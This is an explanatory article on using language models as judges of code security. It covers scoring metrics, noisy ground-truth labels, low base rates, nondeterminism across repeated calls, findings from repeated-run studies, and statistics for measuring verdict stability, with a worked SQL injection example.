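# Repeated calls and chain-of-thought prompts when language models judge security

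## Security judgements and how they are scored

A security vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended, such as handing over other people's records. Human reviewers look for these flaws by reading code, and static analysers scan source code for risky patterns without running it. Since about 2020, researchers have also used language models to look for them, and a model in this role is called a judge. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) counted 227 studies published between January 2020 and June 2025.

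A small example shows what the job involves. This Python function looks up a user by name:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The function pastes whatever the visitor typed into a command in SQL, a language for querying databases. An ordinary name does no harm. But a visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every user in the table. This is an SQL injection, and the repair is short:

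```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

Now the command and the name reach the database separately, and no choice of characters can turn the name into a command.

An item is what the judge assesses, here a function, and a verdict is the judge's answer. The right verdicts here are "vulnerable" for the first function and "safe" for its patched version. Suppose a test set holds 100 such pairs, and a judge calls 70 of the flawed functions and 20 of the patched ones vulnerable. Its recall, the share of vulnerable items it catches, is 70%. Its false-positive rate, the share of safe items it wrongly flags, is 20%. Its precision, the share of its "vulnerable" verdicts that are right, is 70 out of 90, or 78%. Its accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that are right, is 150 out of 200, or 75%.

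### What a judge is asked and what it returns

He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, define a judge as a function that takes the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item and, optionally, a reference answer. It returns a result and, optionally, an explanation and feedback. Security judging usually omits the reference answer, so the result depends almost entirely on how the question states the criteria.

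The commonest question is the barest one, along the lines of "Is the following code vulnerable? Yes or No". Kaniewski and colleagues found this yes-or-no form in 156 of their 227 studies. In 90 studies the judge had to say which type of flaw the code contains, often by its number in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue in which SQL injection is CWE-89. Only 27 studies asked about one named type. (Some studies used more than one form.)

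A yes-or-no verdict can be right for the wrong reason. A judge might call the first `find_user` vulnerable because the function never checks who is asking, miss the injection, and still score a point. A finding, which gives the type of the flaw and its place in the code ("SQL injection, line 2"), would expose the mistake. Asking about one named type also removes much of the ambiguity, but somebody has to know beforehand which flaw to look for. Benchmark designers often do. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (Mou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses coding tasks that are each likely to produce a particular flaw, so the judge only has to decide whether that flaw is present.

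The temperature setting also affects the answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Temperature controls how randomly it then picks one. Near zero, it almost always takes the most probable token, while at 1 it draws in proportion to the probabilities. If "vulnerable" has a probability of 0.8 at the point where the model gives its verdict, then at temperature 1 about one call in five will return something else.

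The other choice is whether the judge reasons in writing before it answers. A chain-of-thought prompt instructs it to do so, either with a stock phrase such as "Let's think step by step" or with a list of steps, such as tracing where the visitor's input enters and where it ends up. Many recent models have built-in reasoning, meaning they were trained to reason before answering even without such a prompt, so removing the prompt does not remove the reasoning.

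### Reviewing code and scoring the models that write it

A development team that runs a judge over its own software cares about the judgement on each item. Someone reads each finding and decides whether to change the code, so a false alarm wastes that person's time, and a missed flaw may reach users.

Researchers who score code-writing models, by contrast, collect hundreds of generated programs to measure what share is insecure. Nobody repairs the programs, and a few wrong verdicts hardly matter if they cancel out, but errors that lean one way shift the score of every model under test. Language-model judges in software engineering mostly evaluate generated code. He and colleagues list 27 studies that do so, out of 42 in their review.

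Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report*, use a language model as judge only where they have no better method. Their benchmark has 98 cases based on real flaws in Alibaba's internal code, across five programming languages. The model under test must write or repair one function inside a complete project. Ordinary tests first check that the function works. If it fails, the model gets the error messages and up to three further attempts. Only working code goes on to the security check, so a model cannot score well with code that is safe because it does nothing.

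For flaws that an attacker can trigger, such as SQL injection, the security check is an exploit test, a program that mounts the attack and looks for the damage. An exploit test for `find_user` could pass in the malicious name and count the rows returned. Weak cryptography has no comparable effect to observe, since a password hashed with an outdated algorithm behaves like any other password until someone cracks it. For weak cryptography, hard-coded secrets and information leaks, Chen and colleagues therefore give the code to an odd-sized panel of different models and take the majority verdict. The question can be very narrow. In their sample case, the panel must call a configuration file unsafe if it contains the database username or password in plain text. These flaw types account for only about half a dozen of the 98 cases, so a model's total score depends overwhelmingly on tests.

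The benchmark also runs every case ten times by default and averages the results. Each round produces a new program rather than judging the same one again. Scores can therefore differ between rounds because of the writer or, in the few panel cases, because of the judges.

Research on fine-tuned models often uses a graded score instead. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on insecure code while aiming to keep the bad habit from spreading into the model's other behaviour. To check whether the resulting models still wrote insecure code, they gave them 100 coding requests from outside the training set. GPT-4o then read each request with the resulting code and rated the code from 0 ("totally secure") to 100 ("totally insecure"). Its prompt told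 it to give a number even when unsure, and ended by stressing that no harmful case should slip through. That last instruction probably increases both recall and false alarms.

Tan and colleagues average the numbers the judge could answer with, weighted by the probability it gives each, instead of using the single number it writes. If the judge puts probability 0.6 on "80", 0.3 on "90" and 0.1 on words that are not numbers, the score is (0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 90) / 0.9, or about 83. If less than 0.25 of the probability falls on numbers, the code returns no score, on the assumption that the judge refused or something went wrong. One call yields roughly the average that many calls at temperature 1 would give. The method depends on the judge giving the number first, with no reasoning before it.

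A graded score preserves differences that a yes-or-no verdict loses, but its meaning is less clear. A score of 60 could mean that the judge rates a flaw as moderate and certain, or as severe but only possible. Recall and the false-positive rate can be calculated only after someone picks a cut-off score, and both depend on that cut-off.

### Where the true labels come from

All of these measures require knowing which items are really vulnerable. That knowledge comes from a few sources, each of which can be wrong in a different way.

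A successful exploit test is about the best evidence there is that code is vulnerable, but a failed one proves much less. Chen and colleagues concede that code may pass their tests and still be open to an attack they did not try. In one of their examples, a Go function builds a `ping` command from a user-supplied host name, and eight tests check whether inputs containing a semicolon, a pipe, a line break or similar can add a second command. The flawed function puts the host name between single quotation marks, so the shell treats seven of the eight inputs as ordinary text. Only the input containing a single quotation mark breaks out, and without that test the flawed function would have passed as safe.

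Expert review covers flaws that no test can trigger, but experts overlook things and can disagree about whether a questionable practice counts as a vulnerability. Expert review is also slow. He et al. cite a survey in which 84% of software engineering researchers called human evaluation problematic, mainly because it takes time, money and specialised knowledge. Collections that rely on manual work therefore tend to be small. SecurityEval, for example, has 121 Python samples.

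Static analysers can label millions of pieces of code, but they sometimes flag secure code and sometimes miss real flaws. Kaniewski and colleagues report the more common complaint, that analysers give too many false warnings. Mou and colleagues found mostly missed flaws when they compared CodeQL, a widely used analyser, with human experts on programs written by language models. CodeQL agreed with the experts on 56% to 71% of programs, depending on the set, and its estimate of the share of secure programs was 34 to 37 percentage points higher than theirs. When judges are scored against labels like these, a judge that finds a real flaw the analyser missed is marked as raising a false alarm.

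Most large collections of real code take their labels from security fixes. When a project repairs a vulnerability, the version before the change is labelled "vulnerable" and the version after it "safe", as with the two versions of `find_user`. If the same change also tidies up unrelated functions, this rule wrongly labels their earlier versions "vulnerable" too. Some repairs take several steps, so the rule labels code "safe" after the first step even though it is still open to attack. The "safe" label is less reliable than the "vulnerable" one, since it often means only that nobody has reported a flaw yet.

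Newer datasets are designed to have less noisy labels. PrimeVul labels a function as vulnerable if it is the only one that the fix changed, or if the public description of the flaw matches it. CleanVul uses a language model to rate, from 0 to 4, how likely a change is to be a security fix. This removes a good deal of noise, but researchers then grade other language models against labels set partly by one model.

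### Why precision collapses when flaws are rare

The judge described earlier, with recall 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 0.2, had a precision of 78% on a test set in which half the items were vulnerable. In real code, the vulnerable share is smaller, which lowers precision. Among 1,000 functions of which 5% are vulnerable, the same judge would catch 35 of the 50 flawed functions and raise false alarms on 190 of the 950 safe ones. Only 35 of its 225 alarms would be correct, a precision of about 16%, so a reviewer would work through more than five false alarms for every real flaw found.

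In general, if *p* is the share of vulnerable items, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *p r* / (*p r* + (1 − *p*) *f*).

When *p* is small, the second term in the denominator dominates, so lowering the false-positive rate raises precision far more than improving recall does. In the example, perfect recall would raise precision from 16% to only 21%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.02 would raise it to 65%.

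The 5% figure is realistic for the large public datasets, though the share varies widely from one dataset to another. The table applies the same hypothetical judge to five of the datasets that Kaniewski and colleagues describe.

| Dataset | Vulnerable share | Precision at recall 0.7, false-positive rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| CrossVul | 50.0% | 78% |
| ReVeal | 9.2% | 26% |
| MegaVul | 5.1% | 16% |
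| PrimeVul | 2.9% | 9% |
| ReposVul | 0.7% | 2% |

Many of these datasets gather code from around known security fixes, so ordinary code probably contains even fewer flaws. But a false-positive rate measured on patched versions of flawed functions may overstate the rate for ordinary safe functions, which look less like flawed ones.

Accuracy is a poor guide when few functions are vulnerable. The example judge gets 79.5% of the 1,000 functions right, while a judge that always answered "safe" would get 95%.

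Conversely, when most programs in a test set are vulnerable, a judge that raises many false alarms can still score well. Mou and colleagues tested 20 models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, on 531 programs, of which 477 were vulnerable. Two of the models, Qwen1.5-14B-chat and ChatGLM3-6B, reached 100% recall and an F1 score of 94.64% (F1 combines precision and recall in one figure). A judge that called every program vulnerable would get the same scores. GPT-4o's 99.58% recall and 94.62% F1 imply false alarms on 52 of the 54 safe programs. Mou and colleagues conclude that almost all the models do well at detection, but their figures support that only for recall.

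### Why ask the same judge twice

Evaluators make repeated calls, which are separate queries with the same item and prompt, for two reasons that match the two uses of a judge. The first is to give a reviewer a steadier verdict on one item. If a judge flags the flawed `find_user` in 70% of calls, a single call has a 30% chance of returning "safe", while the majority of five calls has about a 16% chance.

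A researcher who compares models wants a steadier average over many items. Suppose a judge has that same 70% probability of flagging each of 400 generated programs. The share it flags will typically move by about 2.3 percentage points between runs, even though the programs have not changed. Making five calls per program reduces this to about one point. With single calls, two code-writing models whose true scores are two points apart could easily swap places when someone repeats the evaluation.

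## Why identical calls return different verdicts, and how often

A judge given `find_user` twice with the same prompt can return different verdicts for several reasons. The model may pick its tokens at random. The server may round its calculations differently on each call. If the judge is an agent, a model that opens files and runs tools on its own, it may read different parts of the program each time. The company that hosts the model may also have changed it between calls. Setting the temperature to 0 removes only the random picking.

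### How one token changes a verdict

A language model gives every candidate token *i* a raw score *yᵢ*, and the temperature *T* controls how those scores become probabilities:

P(*i*) = exp(*yᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*yⱼ* / *T*).

Dividing the scores by a *T* below 1 widens the gaps between them. The earlier judge answers "vulnerable" with probability 0.8 at temperature 1. If it otherwise answers "safe", the odds of "vulnerable" are 4 to 1. At temperature 0.5 the odds become 4², or 16 to 1. At 0.2 they become 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, so only about one call in a thousand returns "safe".

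Lowering the temperature reduces disagreement between calls much less when the two verdicts are almost equally likely. If their probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45 at temperature 1, the less likely verdict still appears in about 27% of calls at temperature 0.2.

Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, show such a change in codechat-bison, a Google model of the time. They asked it, at temperature 0.2, whether a C function contained an out-of-bounds write, which means writing past the end of the memory that the program has reserved. It did. The function reserves four bytes per input character, but it turns each ampersand into five characters, so an input of 31 ampersands needs at least 155 bytes and gets 129. The model's first response opened with "Yes" and blamed a missing length check. Its fifth opened with "No" and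 explained that a counter kept every write inside the reserved memory. (Both explanations are wrong. The function does check the length of the input, and the counter prevents nothing.)

The opening word matters so much because a model computes each token from everything before it, including its own earlier output. After "Yes", the most likely continuation is a reason for yes. If the judge reasons before it answers, identical calls can diverge at any point in the reasoning. A sentence such as "the input has already been cleaned" makes a verdict of "safe" likely, whether or not the sentence is true.

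Longer answers give two runs more chances to diverge. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated penetration testing, gives a bound. If a run contains *L* sampled decisions, and each has a probability of at most *κ* of coming out the same way twice, then two runs match at every step with probability at most *κ*ᴸ. For *κ* = 0.99, this bound is 37% with 100 decisions and under 1% with 500. The paper concludes that taking a decision away from the model altogether improves stability far more than lowering the temperature. Its example is severity, which a program can read from a fixed table.

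The bound applies to whole runs, though, and most differences between runs don't change the verdict. Two calls can word an explanation quite differently and still both label line 2 an SQL injection, so verdicts repeat much more often than texts do.

### Why temperature 0 is not enough

At temperature 0 the model always picks the token with the highest score, but the scores themselves can change between identical calls because computers round numbers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) illustrates this with a short calculation. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. The result of a long sum therefore depends on the order of the additions, and a language model computes many long sums for every token.

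Thinking Machines Lab attributes the differences between identical calls mainly to batching. A server handles requests from several users together, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up the sums. Other people's traffic can therefore change the last digits of a judge's scores. This usually makes no difference, but it can swap two tokens that are almost tied for first place. Another common explanation is that a graphics processor's cores finish in an unpredictable order. The lab rejects this as the main cause because the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same processor, gives exactly the same result every time.

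The lab tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model (anyone can download and run it), at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of the 1,000 responses began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City", and the texts diverged further from there. When the lab replaced the standard software with routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

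The fix makes the model slower. In the lab's own test, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. Evaluators who run their own judge can accept the slowdown, but customers of a commercial service can use the fix only if the provider offers it. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that setting a fixed random seed is no substitute, because a seed controls only the random draws, not rounding.

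A judge that is almost evenly split on an item will still give the same verdict 1,000 times on deterministic software, so the evaluator can't tell from repeated calls that a trivial change could have reversed it.

Rounding differences also affect borderline items most. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports measurements of token probabilities across several processors, models and batch sizes. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Evaluators still commonly assume that temperature 0 gives reproducible output, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists language-model judging among the practices that rely on that assumption.

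In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times each, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs. Agreement between runs depended heavily on the task. When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs on 99.6% of questions about following directions, but on only 50% of college mathematics questions. None of its mathematics answers had the same wording in all ten runs.

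None of these tasks involved security, and the models are old, but two of the findings probably still apply to judges. Longer outputs were less stable, so judges that reason at length may be less stable too. Llama-3-8B became fully deterministic when Atil and colleagues ran it on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, which fits the explanation that Thinking Machines Lab later gave. Stability also differs between models. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that, at temperature 0, gpt-4o-mini produced different text about a quarter of the time, and the smaller llama3.1-8b less than a tenth of the time.

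### Agents that take different paths

A judge that receives one function sees the same code in every call, but an agent that receives a whole project chooses which files to open, and those choices can also differ between runs. If the agent never opens the file that contains the flaw, it cannot report it.

*Evaluating AI Vulnerability Detection* (DeLancey, 2025) describes a test in which Semgrep researchers ran the same prompt on the same web application three times and got 3, 6 and 11 vulnerabilities. DeLancey attributes the differences to compaction, in which an agent summarises what it has read to save space and loses details such as function names. That is plausible, but the article includes no test that separates the effect of compaction from that of ordinary sampling. Semgrep sponsored the article and sells a competing product, a static analyser.

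Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, found plenty of variation even after removing most of the agents' freedom to explore. Their system, built at IBM Research, uses fixed rules to pick out suspicious places in a project as candidates, and a language-model agent then decides whether each one is a real bug. They scanned one version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with gpt-5-mini, giving the agents the same 8,115 candidates in the same 1,345 batches each time.

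Each of the ten runs reported between 125 and 147 findings, but which findings they reported varied. Together they flagged 243 different places in the code, of which only 56 appeared in every run and 55 appeared in just one. Almost all the disagreement came from changed verdicts, with an agent calling a candidate a bug in one run and a false alarm in another. Crashed or unfinished calls explained very little of it.

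Of the places that any of these ten runs reported, only 23% appeared in all ten. The share of all candidates that got the same verdict every time was much higher, at 93.1%, because most candidates were easy to dismiss. Agreement on harmless code raises that figure but doesn't help anyone who reads the findings.

The 509 candidates that switched between "bug" and "false alarm" were also concentrated in only 153 of the 1,345 batches. Switches had a correlation of 0.71 within a batch and almost none between batches. Wu and colleagues infer that the agent partly judges each batch as a whole. For example, if it concludes early that a file handles only trusted input, it can dismiss every candidate in that file as a false alarm.

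Free exploration probably adds to this variation. The findings from ten runs of OpenAI's Codex security tool on the same code overlapped much less than those from the ten runs of the IBM system. Wu and colleagues caution that the comparison is loose because the two tools report findings at different stages.

### Changes behind the same model name

A provider can replace the model behind a name, change the software that serves it or move it to other hardware, all without telling customers. These changes are hard to detect from verdicts alone, because verdicts vary even when nothing has changed.

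Token probabilities give a finer signal but are also noisy. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) prompted GPT-4.1 with the single letter "x" over two weeks and recorded the log probabilities of the returned tokens. The values fluctuated even though the request never changed. The paper therefore treats each value as a draw from a distribution and tests statistically whether two sets of values come from the same one. A lasting shift, unlike a single odd value, suggests that something in the service has changed.

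An evaluator who wants to measure only the judge's own variation should make the repeated calls close together in time and record the exact model version. Few studies can completely rule out a change in the service, and one of the security studies below had to spread its runs over several weeks.

### What repeated security tests have found

Ullah and colleagues ran one of the earliest tests of whether models give the same security verdict when asked repeatedly. Their benchmark covers eight models and 228 pieces of code, but the repetition test used only four of those pieces: a C function with an out-of-bounds write, a Python function with an SQL injection, and the repaired version of each. In the main results, five models each answered six prompts ten times for every piece of code. At temperature 0.2, all five changed their answer at least once. At temperature 0, three became fully consistent,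 including GPT-3.5. Google's chat-bison differed from its usual answer in one of 240 calls.

GPT-4 was the other exception. On one item, the flawed C function, it gave mixed verdicts under four of the six prompts at temperature 0.2 and under the same four at temperature 0. With one of these prompts, it was right in six of ten calls at 0.2 and in four of ten at 0. The test covered only four items and used 2023 models, so it shows that verdicts can vary at temperature 0 but not how often they do in general.

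Current models vary too, at least when they search whole projects. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the source code of four WordPress plugins (add-ons for a widely used website system), each with one known flaw that an attacker could exploit without logging in. The researchers ran each model three times on every plugin with each of five prompts, which produced 360 reports. Two of them then checked whether each report described the known flaw. A model counts as consistent on a plugin and prompt if it found the flaw in all three runs or in none.

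| Model | Known flaw found, runs 1 / 2 / 3 | Same result in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% / 50% / 45% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 (Codex) | 45% / 50% / 45% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% / 70% / 65% | 75% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 50% / 35% / 60% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35% / 35% / 35% | 50% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 35% / 30% / 45% | 50% |

Qwen 3.5 shows most clearly how a stable average can hide inconsistent verdicts. Its detection rate was exactly 35% in every run, yet on half of the plugin-and-prompt combinations it found the flaw in some runs and missed it in others. These changes cancelled out in the average, but a developer who scans a plugin only once could still miss a flaw that another run would have found.

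The consistency figures are inflated for all six models, because none of them ever found the flaw in one plugin, Responsive Lightbox. That plugin accounts for five of each model's 20 combinations, and all five count as consistent. Without them, the two Qwen models were each consistent in only five of 15 combinations, and Gemini in 14.

Some of the variation may have come from the services themselves. Neef and colleagues used basic subscriptions to the commercial models, and the usage limits forced them to spread the experiment over several weeks. They say it is unclear how this affected the results.

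### Which findings come back

WordPress plugins are large, and Neef and colleagues did not have time to check all of the more than 1,600 findings in their reports. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) used ten JavaScript web applications small enough to follow every finding from run to run. They tested five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models, where "Medium", "High" and "Max" are settings of the same model. Each configuration scanned each application five times with the same prompt, for 250 scans in all. The models could read the project files but not the list of expected findings.

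That list of 44 findings came from Snyk Code, a static analyser. Tal and colleagues counted a model's finding as a match if it named the same type of flaw. All five authors work for Snyk, which sells the analyser. The analyser also ran five times and inevitably scored 100% each time, because it was compared with its own output. Tal and colleagues acknowledge this circularity. They present the benchmark as a study of repeatability and agreement, and do not claim that the list is complete.

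Across the five configurations, the models produced 158 findings that matched the list, counting a finding once for each configuration that reported it. Of these, 134 (85%) appeared in all five runs. The models also produced 161 findings that were not on the list, of which only 22 (14%) appeared in all five runs and 80 appeared in one.

| Configuration | Matched findings | In all five runs | Other findings | In all five runs | In one run only |
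|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 Medium | 25 | 25 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 High | 26 | 25 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Opus 4.7 Max | 35 | 26 | 36 | 6 | 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 Medium | 36 | 29 | 60 | 5 | 37 |
| Sonnet 4.6 High | 36 | 29 | 54 | 5 | 25 |

True findings probably do recur more often than false ones, since a model should detect an obvious flaw every time. But the scoring exaggerates the difference. A matched finding only had to name the right type of flaw to count as recurring, while any other finding had to name the same type, file and line. If a model reported the same unlisted problem at line 40 in one run and line 41 in the next, the benchmark counted two separate findings that each appeared once.

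Three configurations produced 150 of the 161 other findings. The two Opus 4.6 configurations reported very few findings outside the list and mostly repeated them across calls. But their recall against the list was also lower, at about 68% compared with about 81% for the two Sonnet configurations. Some of their stability therefore comes from reporting only the most obvious flaws.

The 85% also excludes matches the models never made. Five configurations and 44 listed findings give 220 possible matches. The models made 158 of them in at least one of five runs and missed the other 62 in all five.

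### Flaws that turn up once in many runs

Five runs provide little information about a flaw that a judge rarely finds. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, security researcher Heelan (2025) ran each model he tested 100 times on one flaw, which he had found by hand in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The flaw is a use-after-free, meaning that the kernel frees a piece of memory during login and can then go on using it. He gave OpenAI's o3 about 3,300 lines of relevant code and told it to look for use-after-free flaws.

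The model found the flaw in 8 of the 100 runs. Heelan counts 66 runs in which it reported no bug and 28 with false alarms, which adds up to 102, so at least one of the figures must be slightly off. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in three runs and Sonnet 3.5 in none. (Eight against three is too small a gap to show that o3 is the better judge of this code.)

o3 found the flaw in 8% of runs, so someone who ran it once would most likely have concluded that it could not find the flaw. It takes nine runs to have a better than even chance of finding it at least once. When Heelan supplied about 12,000 lines, the rate fell to 1 in 100, and an even chance would take 69 runs. But those longer runs also found a similar flaw elsewhere in the kernel that he had not known about, which is the one in his title. Heelan compares the method to fuzzing, in which a tester feeds a program huge numbers of random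 inputs until one breaks it. The comparison holds only if someone can check the results with little effort, and he puts the ratio of real findings to noise at about 1 to 50.

### The newest models

Later models are much stronger, but their runs still differ. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) tested 24 combinations of model and agent software, running each twice on a production TypeScript system. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. An agent investigated about 150 suspicious files, and the same model then rechecked each of its findings in a separate session. The researchers counted only the security findings that survived this check and a further review.

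The overlap between a model's two runs, measured as the number of findings in both runs divided by the number in either, ranged from 0.35 to 0.83 depending on the model. An average single run therefore contained between 68% and 91% of what the two runs found together. These findings were confirmed, so current models sometimes find a real flaw in one run and miss it in another.

The recheck can also discard real findings. The models rejected 1,232 of their own reports at this stage, and the later review judged 680 of those to be real, although many duplicated findings that the model had kept. A run's final results may therefore omit a flaw that the agent found.

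Two runs per model give only a rough estimate of how often verdicts differ. For Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the reasoning setting changed between runs, so the repeated calls were not strictly identical. The study does not cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, the flagship models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in September 2026, and comparable repeated-run figures for them do not appear to be available yet.

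Variation between runs also complicates comparisons between models. In the Pillow experiment, one gpt-5-mini run contained 78% of the findings that the much more expensive GPT-5.5 reported. Two gpt-5-mini runs overlapped by about the same amount, 79%. Someone who ran each model only once could easily have attributed the difference between their lists to the models, even though rerunning gpt-5-mini changes its list about as much.

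### Steady verdicts that are wrong

Repeatability, or how often repeated calls give the same verdict, does not guarantee accuracy. In the test by Ullah and colleagues, GPT-3.5 never changed its answer at temperature 0, but it did not distinguish the flawed C function from its repaired version. Under five of the six prompts, it called both safe in all ten calls, and under the sixth it called both vulnerable.

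Gemini was the most consistent of the models that Neef and colleagues tested, yet it found the known flaw in only 48% of its runs. No model found the Responsive Lightbox plugin's flaw in 90 total attempts. The plugin cleans a visitor's text to make it harmless, then rewrites the cleaned text in a way that lets an attacker's code back in. The logs of the models that examined the right lines contain the same mistaken assumption that cleaned text must be safe. The flaw also requires a setting that is off by default, which may have led some models to skip the code.

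In one project from the Snyk benchmark, the models reported an SQL injection in all 25 runs, but it was a false alarm. The project builds an SQL command by pasting in a visitor's username, exactly as `find_user` does, and passes it to a function called `dbQuery`. That function only prints the text to a log and returns an empty list. There is no database to inject into, so Snyk Code was right not to report a vulnerability.

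In the other project, the models again reported an unlisted SQL injection in all 25 runs. This time the command does go to a database, and Tal and colleagues think the models probably found a real flaw that Snyk Code had missed. Both findings appeared in every run, so one has to read the code to tell them apart. If the models gave the same line each time, these two cases account for ten of the 22 unlisted findings that appeared in all five runs.

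The second project also shows that a judge can be consistent and still miss flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 High scored an F1 of 40.0% on it in all five runs. Each time it missed every listed path traversal, a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. It also missed two of the three places where the application fails to limit how much work a visitor can demand. The 40% is somewhat harsh because the scoring treats the probable SQL injection as a false alarm, but the missed flaws would count against the model under any scoring.

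Repeated calls can't catch flaws that never reach the language model. The version of Pillow that Wu and colleagues scanned contains 21 vulnerabilities that became public later. A typical run reported one of them, and ten runs together reported four. But the fixed rules at the start of the pipeline had passed only five of the 21 to the model, so repeating its calls could not have found the other 16.

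## How to measure run-to-run variance

Suppose a judge reads six functions and gives five verdicts on each, where V means "vulnerable" and S means "safe".

| Item | Five calls | Calls answering V | Flip rate | Chance that two calls disagree | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | V V V V V | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| B | V V S V V | 4 | 20% | 40% | 0.72 |
| C | S V V S V | 3 | 40% | 60% | 0.97 |
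| D | S S S V S | 1 | 20% | 40% | 0.72 |
| E | S S S S S | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| F | S S S S S | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Mean | | 2.2 | 13% | 23% | 0.40 |

None of these statistics uses the true labels, so function F scores as perfectly repeatable even if all five verdicts on it are wrong.

### Statistics for a table of verdicts

The flip rate is the share of calls that disagree with the most common verdict on an item. If *v* of *k* calls answer "vulnerable", it is

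flip rate = 1 − max(*v*, *k* − *v*) / *k*.

The chance that two different calls on the same item disagree is

disagreement = 2*v*(*k* − *v*) / (*k*(*k* − 1)).

The share of pairs of calls that disagree is usually higher than the share of calls that depart from the majority. On item C, two of five calls depart from the majority, but six of the ten possible pairs disagree. Someone who wants to know how often a rerun would change a verdict needs the pairwise figure.

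The flip rate also depends on the number of calls. If a judge is evenly split on an item, the flip rate approaches 50% as the number of calls grows, but it averages only 31% with five calls because one verdict always gets at least three of the five. Flip rates from studies with different *k* are therefore not comparable. The disagreement formula is correct on average for any *k* of 2 or more.

Some papers call pairwise disagreement the "flip rate." *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare two models' answers to 50 general prompts, ten times each at temperature 0, and reports a flip rate of 6.4%. That figure appears to be the share of pairs of runs that disagree. The share of runs that differ from the most common verdict would be roughly 4%.

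Entropy measures how widely the verdicts spread over the possible outcomes:

*H* = −Σ *q* log₂ *q*,

where *q* is the share of calls with each outcome. With two outcomes it runs from 0 to 1 bit and adds little to the flip rate. It is more useful when a judge can also abstain. Six "vulnerable" and four "safe" verdicts have a flip rate of 40%, and so do six "vulnerable", two "safe" and two refusals, but the entropy rises from 0.97 to 1.37 bits.

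Fleiss' kappa adjusts for agreement that would occur by chance. If *P* is the share of pairs of calls that agree and *Pₑ* the share expected by chance, then

κ = (*P* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*).

In the table, *P* is 1 − 0.233 = 0.767. The judge answers "vulnerable" in 13 of 30 calls, or 43.3%, so two verdicts drawn at random from the whole table would match with probability 0.433² + 0.567² = 0.509. Kappa is therefore 0.258 / 0.491, or about 0.52. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

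The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between items. To calculate it, code "vulnerable" as 1 and "safe" as 0. The variance within items is half the mean disagreement, here 0.117. The six items' shares of "vulnerable" verdicts (1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0) have a variance of 0.183, but some of that is noise from having only five calls per item. Subtracting 0.117 / 5 leaves 0.159 for real differences between items, so

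ICC = 0.159 / (0.159 + 0.117) = 0.58.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, explains why the subtraction is necessary. Noisy estimates spread out more than the true values, so noise looks like a real difference. For yes-or-no verdicts, the ICC and Fleiss' kappa converge as the number of items grows. The ICC also works for graded scores, where basic kappa would treat 70 and 71 as being as far apart as 0 and 100.

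### Why kappa falls when flaws are rare

Suppose the same judge gives five verdicts on each of 100 functions, once on a balanced test set and once on a set where it rarely sees a flaw.

| | Balanced set | Rare-flaw set |
|---|---|---|
| Functions flagged in all five calls | 45 | 1 |
| In four calls | 5 | 0 |
| In one call | 5 | 10 |
| Never | 45 | 89 |
| Pairs of calls that agree | 96% | 96% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.92 | 0.31 |
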